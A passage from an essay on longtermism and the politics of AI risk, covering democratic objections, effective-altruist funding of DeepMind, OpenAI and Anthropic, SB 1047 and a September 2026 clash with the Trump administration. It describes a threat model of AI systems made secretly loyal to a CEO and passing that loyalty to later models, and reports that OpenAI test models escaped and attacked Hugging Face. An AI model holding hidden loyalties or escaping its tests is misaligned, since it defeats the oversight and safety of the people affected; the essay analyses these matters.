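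Critics also question the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another forum post, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology may not have to keep developing. Cremer and Kemp add that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the armies, states and technology firms likely to run it are also the ones building the most dangerous technologies. They cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Because war might come without warning, the United States gave the president sole power to launch an attack that could kill tens of millions, and surrounded the weapons with secrecy that weakened democratic control.

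### Speaking for people who cannot vote

Longtermists can reply that democracy also leaves people out. People born after 2100 will live with the results of today's decisions about AI and the climate but cannot vote on them, so someone alive now has to speak for them. Courts similarly appoint a guardian to represent a young child in a custody dispute. But a judge chooses the guardian and can replace her, whereas longtermists have appointed themselves.

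The number of future people makes this more troubling. On the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴, they outnumber the living by 12,500 to one. If each of them had a vote, whoever voted on their behalf would decide every election, without knowing what they wanted or which of them would ever exist.

Existing institutions avoid the problem by letting representatives of future generations advise but not decide. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise and criticise public bodies but cannot overrule them. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and did not fill it again after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Living voters and their representatives can abolish such offices, which makes the offices compatible with democracy but also weak.

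MacAskill and John have proposed citizens' assemblies that would likewise advise governments on behalf of future generations. Cremer and Kemp also favour assemblies, and note that those on climate change have recommended sweeping reforms, but they want them to judge the recommendations of existential-risk researchers. An assembly that could reject a surveillance plan, for example, would have some power over longtermists, whereas one that can only suggest ways to protect the future has to accept the question they set for it. Neither kind fully solves the problem of who takes part, since an assembly of British citizens cannot accept a risk on behalf of Kenyans.

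Ord offers another answer, the Long Reflection, in which humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then take its time to discuss what its potential is. Nobody would have to choose the goal today. Cremer and Kemp object that we cannot protect our potential before we know what it is. They acknowledge that this is less of a problem for asteroids and nuclear winter, which almost everyone wants to avoid. It is a serious problem for AI. If the world banned advanced AI for good, people would disagree about whether the ban had protected humanity's potential or destroyed it. Ord himself seems to have ruled out one outcome of the discussion, because he lists a world that completely renounces further technological progress among the dystopias that people might be misled into choosing.

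### Longtermists against concentrated power

Longtermists have recently paid more attention to the danger that a few people might use AI to take control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. A head of state could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. The chief executive of an AI company could order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on, eventually to military robots. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons or plan a takeover.

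Forethought wants outside experts to test AI models. It wants companies to check the models for secret loyalties and share AI capabilities with several independent parties, and it wants armies to buy AI from more than one supplier so that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought says its research was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours, which now ranks extreme concentration of power second on its list of the world's problems.

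In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a future in which a handful of oligarchs hold power without a coup. They decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes, while elections continue and voters are content because they are getting rich. Torres or Gebru could have written much of this. Hadshar's scenario is hard to reconcile with the idea that longtermists never question the power of their funders, especially as Forethought names the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to plot a coup.

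This work answers only part of the democratic objection. Forethought advises governments to avoid concentrating AI development in one project "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". Bostrom's argument relies on the same kind of exception, and someone would have to decide when it applied. Forethought also addresses its recommendations to companies and governments. They are meant to stop one person from seizing control of AI, but several companies could follow them all and still build systems that most people did not want.

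Cremer and Kemp would give the public a say in that decision. They expect citizens to be cautious, as many have been about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But the voters in Hadshar's scenario are happy with a system that makes them rich, and voters like these might approve a very dangerous technology by a large majority.

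## Who has gained from the politics of AI risk

A small group that decides for humanity is more worrying if it also profits from its decisions. Many critics think longtermists have profited, because the warnings about AI came from the same circles that built the leading AI companies. Some members of those circles have become very rich, but they have also taken opposite sides in a fight over whether governments should restrain AI at all.

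### The people who feared AI and the companies that build it

People who worried about AI helped to start or fund three of the leading AI companies. Yudkowsky helped the founders of DeepMind, the first of the three, meet Thiel, as Hagey (2025) recounts in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting and won Thiel's interest by talking about bishops and knights. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start it. Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021, partly over safety concerns.

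| Company | Backer | Amount | Gift or investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Thiel's Founders Fund | $2.3 million | Investment, for nearly half the company |
| DeepMind, later rounds | Tallinn | Stake of about 1 percent | Investment |
| OpenAI, 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | Gift, with a seat on the board |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz and others | $124 million | Investment |
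| Anthropic, 2022 | Bankman-Fried (lead), Tallinn and others | $580 million | Investment |

The figure for Thiel comes from Blockworks. Tallinn reported his own stake in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, where he objected that the title made him sound like a founding backer. The totals for Anthropic come from Anthropic (2021) and the company's later announcement, and they include money from investors with no known interest in longtermism.

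Only the grant to OpenAI was a gift. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant could not earn Open Philanthropy a return, but it gave the foundation influence. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's director, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety work with one other member. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected this partnership to do more good than the research the grant would fund. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks.

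The same document discloses that Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this, but a foundation with such close ties to a company is badly placed to judge that company.

Critics say Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI sped up a company that Open Philanthropy itself considered potentially dangerous. Defenders of the grant answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere or turned to commercial investors sooner. That is plausible because Musk and other backers had already pledged up to $1 billion. But if the money made little difference, the case for the grant depends on what the board seat achieved, and there is little public evidence about that.

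Longtermists had helped OpenAI grow, but they could not control it once its commercial backers disagreed with them. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, two directors with ties to effective altruism, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, joined two others in voting to fire Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

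The investors in Anthropic had an ordinary financial interest in its success. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million, and the managers of FTX's bankruptcy later sold the shares for roughly $1.3 billion to repay creditors. Investors may also hope to make a company more careful, so these investments do not prove that the investors were motivated by greed.

The critics' best evidence is the argument that led people who feared AI to build it. Someone will build AGI, the argument goes, so careful people should build it first. Staying ahead takes enormous sums of money, so they need products to sell. Each company that follows this reasoning gives the others another rival. The journalist Cade Metz, in a talk summarised by Wharton, calls it a paradox that those who warn most loudly about AI are among its most aggressive builders, and attributes it partly to ambition and ego. *The Economist*,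 in a generally friendly leader reprinted by Hindustan Times, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, argues that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers would be in control, and that they probably accelerated AI by adding to the competition.

A person who reasons this way concludes that he ought to run one of the most valuable companies in the world. That is good reason to distrust his reasoning, but it doesn't show that he took up the fear of AI for the money. When DeepMind was seeking funding, a prominent AI researcher told Hassabis his plan was "just nonsense", according to Blockworks. Few people then expected to get rich from AGI. And Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to spread the fear, wants the companies he inspired to stop.

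### "Safety" as a shield

Gebru and Torres argue that AI companies use the language of safety to avoid responsibility. Engineers normally test whether a product does a specific job, such as whether a bridge can carry a certain load or a drug can treat a certain illness. A company that promises a system able to do almost anything cannot list everything it should test. On this view, calling the work "AI safety" gives such a system an unearned reputation for careful engineering. It also makes the company look like humanity's guardian if the main danger is a machine that might one day escape control.

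Companies can answer that they test for particular dangers, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. These tests do not prove that a system is safe in general, but they can cost a company money. In September 2026, according to *The Economist*, OpenAI abandoned the release of its latest model because it appeared too dangerous in testing. A company that wanted only a good reputation would have had a strong reason to release it.

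Anthropic is the hardest case to judge, because safety is both its stated purpose and its brand. Early in 2026 it risked a $200 million contract by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then barred federal agencies from doing business with it. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist, suspected a marketing strategy. He told The American Conservative, for its article *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand*, that the dispute let Anthropic's employees feel welcome among liberals. The magazine pointed out that Claude was already helping military planners choose targets in Iran, through Palantir's software, and that Anthropic's staff had attended a closed meeting with CIA officials in 2023.

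Poulson's theory has some support. Claude overtook ChatGPT in app downloads that March, so the dispute probably won Anthropic some customers. But nobody could have been sure beforehand that they would make up for losing the government's business. The evidence about Iran is more damaging, because it shows how narrow the company's restrictions were. Claude was part of a targeting system, which a reader who knew only that Anthropic had defied the Pentagon would not have guessed.

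Another complaint is that Anthropic compromised its principles to compete. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, an article on a right-wing site, notes that just before the dispute the company loosened its safety policy, saying that strict standards would hold it back in a fast-growing market. It was also taking money from Qatar's state investment fund. These facts suggest that a company's voluntary promises are a poor substitute for law, though they don't show that Anthropic's worry about autonomous weapons was insincere.

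Anthropic's share prospectus contains more than 90 pages of warnings to investors about dangers, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Σίλικον Βάλεϊ* (2026), a Greek summary of a Fortune column by the economist Elizabeth Scharpf. She accuses Silicon Valley of "virtue-washing", or using generous pledges to excuse reckless greed. We can't tell from the prospectus whether she is right about Anthropic, since American companies list every serious risk they can think of in these documents, partly because investors who were warned find it harder to sue. A warning about extinction therefore helps protect the company from lawsuits by its shareholders, but not by people its products harm.

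### Why a company might ask for regulation

In September 2026 Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, a question quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. One common answer is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson argues in *The Resurgent Doomers*, an episode of his show, that Anthropic wants Washington to freeze its competitors before free models from companies such as Meta catch up.

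Suppose that obeying a safety law costs every AI company $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. The large company might be glad to pay if the law drove the small one out of business.

Companies in other industries have also supported regulation that could benefit them. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that gave the government power to regulate tobacco. Its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to win customers from Marlboro, the leading brand. Cancer charities also supported the law. A company can gain from a rule that protects the public, so its support is not a reason to think the rule is bad.

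A charge of capture has to rest on what a law requires and whom it exempts. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so nearly all start-ups would have been exempt. Erickson's argument is stronger for free models. Under the bill, a developer that published a powerful model might have been liable for harm that strangers did with a modified copy. That was a much greater worry for Meta than for Anthropic, which keeps its models on its own computers.

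OpenAI's behaviour fits another explanation, which is that asking for regulation in general does a company no harm and makes it look responsible. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. The following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* similarly complains that the companies calling for a slowdown in 2026 wanted to regulate themselves.

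### The fight over SB 1047 and what followed

Fear of extinction did not simply serve the technology industry, since it also inspired legislation that the industry did not welcome. SB 1047 is the clearest example. One of the bill's official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that had received money from Open Philanthropy. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue a company whose model caused a disaster.

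OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked the legislature to weaken it and got many of the changes it wanted, including fewer penalties for companies whose models had not yet harmed anyone. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill although he owned an AI company. The screen actors' union and more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies also supported it. Opponents had complained that the bill would crush small companies, but the governor said he vetoed it because it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

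The laws that followed were milder. California's 2025 law, which Anthropic endorsed, kept the safety plans but dropped the audits. New York passed a similar law the same year, after the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. Critics can fairly say that companies accepted regulation only once it required little of them, but the companies would have avoided even these rules if nobody had pressed for them.

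The two sides then began spending heavily on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political committee to promote light national rules in place of state laws. It raised about $125 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored his state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, started a network to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

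Anthropic may have made its gift out of principle or to gain an advantage over its competitors OpenAI and Meta. Either way, the claim that talk of extinction serves the whole AI industry is hard to reconcile with people in the industry paying $125 million to oppose such talk.

### September 2026

The dispute entered national politics in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material* says the post drew 170 million views. It also says that right-wing users suspected a coordinated campaign and began tracing the funding of AI safety groups, and that the words "effective altruism" kept turning up. That weekend Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed, according to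 Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. People were already alarmed because experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face.

Trump replied on September 14 with six posts on his social network. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and compared it to the investigation into his links with Russia and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his fellow podcasters suggested that the latest alarm was a "psyop", a planned campaign of psychological manipulation, timed for the midterm elections.

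The Defense Department then attacked effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the department's post "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a senior official there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that on September 16 an account linked to the department promised that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". The following week a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, describe it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026). The memo accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living, and it listed Amodei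 among the people who had built their network.

Some of the factual claims behind this campaign are right. Donors linked to effective altruism have paid for much of the work on AI safety, and many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement. Amodei and his sister say they are not effective altruists, but Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure shows how close they were to one of the movement's main funders. Torres also calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, published four days after Trump's posts. Torres worries that the company's shares will bring the movement billions of dollars, while Trump's advisers worry that the movement will slow AI down.

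None of this shows that the warnings are false. A network of donors can explain why so many people were ready to comment on Coxon's post, but not why OpenAI's models broke out of a test. A writer at Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, finds the ideas of effective altruists and longtermists absurd and is troubled that so many people who warn about AI hold them, but he adds that their absurdity does not make AI safe. Some conservatives also objected to dismissing the warnings. PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) argues that the country should heed them and slow down where prudent, and that calling them a manufactured hoax is unhelpful.

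Singer defended the movement in his newsletter article *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026). He said that effective altruists had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, while the administration attacking them had cut aid to the world's poorest people. This is a strong reply to the charge that the movement does not care about the living, but it has little bearing on whether the movement has too much influence over AI. On AI, he argued that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that it might not follow instructions, and that events had proved them right.

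Trump's side also has financial interests. The New Republic reports that he has spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies with AI projects. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites fears that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI has kept high. If financial interests discredit Coxon's warning, they also discredit the president's reassurance. The campaign does not seem to have calmed people. In a Politico poll that Forlini describes, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

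### Which elite does each side mean?

Trump's allies see the elite as Californian liberals, academics and rich donors who want to impose their morals on an elected government. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* calls the movement a secular cult with wealthy patrons and a foothold in elite universities. It also accuses effective altruists of coming close to eugenics by valuing people for their mental abilities. Torres and Gebru make a similar charge from the left, although they would reject Dossier's view that family, God and country should come first.

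The New Republic's October essay, which focuses on the very rich, argues that effective altruists tend to defer to a chosen elite, excuse the concentration of wealth and power, and disregard what ordinary people want. It acknowledges that this is not true of all of them and that many fund worthy projects. It also describes their conflict with Trump's supporters as real, but notes that the two camps overlap.

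Monthly Review's *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, a socialist account published before the September quarrel, defines the group much more broadly, putting Amodei and Altman alongside Thiel, Sacks and Andreessen. All of them, it argues, want public money and political favours for AI, and Trump has given the industry tax cuts, subsidies for chips and data centres, and military work. In this account, effective altruism is one of several creeds that make this look like progress. Another is effective accelerationism, whose followers want AGI as soon as possible.

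The accounts from left and right can both be true, but of different periods. Until about 2022, people who feared AI mostly helped the industry, by founding companies, investing in them and attracting talented staff. Since then, many of them have supported laws that the rest of the industry dislikes. Longtermism can therefore appear either to build AI companies or to threaten them, depending on which period is studied.

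The accounts conflict about the present. Trump's allies say that effective altruists would cripple the AI industry, while Monthly Review treats their ideas as part of the industry's justification. A general slowdown would hurt Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly every AI developer, and no version of the doctrine can both cause that slowdown and prevent it. Monthly Review itself gives evidence of the conflict. It quotes a manifesto in which Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the ideas that have demoralised society, and it mentions that Thiel has linked effective altruists with the Antichrist.

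A socialist could reply that members of a ruling class often quarrel. In the 1840s British landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, while factory owners wanted cheap bread so they could pay lower wages. They fought fiercely, but neither side wanted the workers to own the land or the mills. Similarly, Amodei and Andreessen disagree about how fast to build AI and who should supervise it, but both expect private companies to build it and investors to keep most of the profits. This is Monthly Review's best point. It explains what the opponents don't discuss, but not which side each of them takes.

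A conflict among elites with different business interests explains much of the politics of AI risk better than a single class interest does. Nvidia gains from every new data centre. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that want few rules, and Meta has published models that outsiders can modify. Anthropic has a reputation for safety and would lose less than its rivals from laws that required it.

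It fits some people badly, however. Musk supported a bill that would have bound his own company. The employees who signed a letter for SB 1047 asked the state to restrain the firms that paid them. Outside the industry, the PJ Media writer has little in common with Evan Greer, the director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, but both take the danger seriously. Greer also wants companies to answer for the harm they have already done, and wrote in a statement quoted by Truthout that nobody can really trust what "these self-interested billionaires" say. Torres, who considers effective altruism a dangerous cult, supports a moratorium on AGI. These people don't share an employer, a party or a philosophy, so their agreement about the danger is hard to attribute to anybody's financial interest.

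Longtermist ideas can support either side. Accelerationists also appeal to the vast number of beings who might live in the future, and conclude that delay would mean the loss of untold numbers of those lives. A technology investor who accepts the appeal to future lives can therefore choose whichever conclusion suits his portfolio. Some investors surely have, and the wishful thinking that critics suspect is much easier to see in them than in Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic two months before its shares went on sale.
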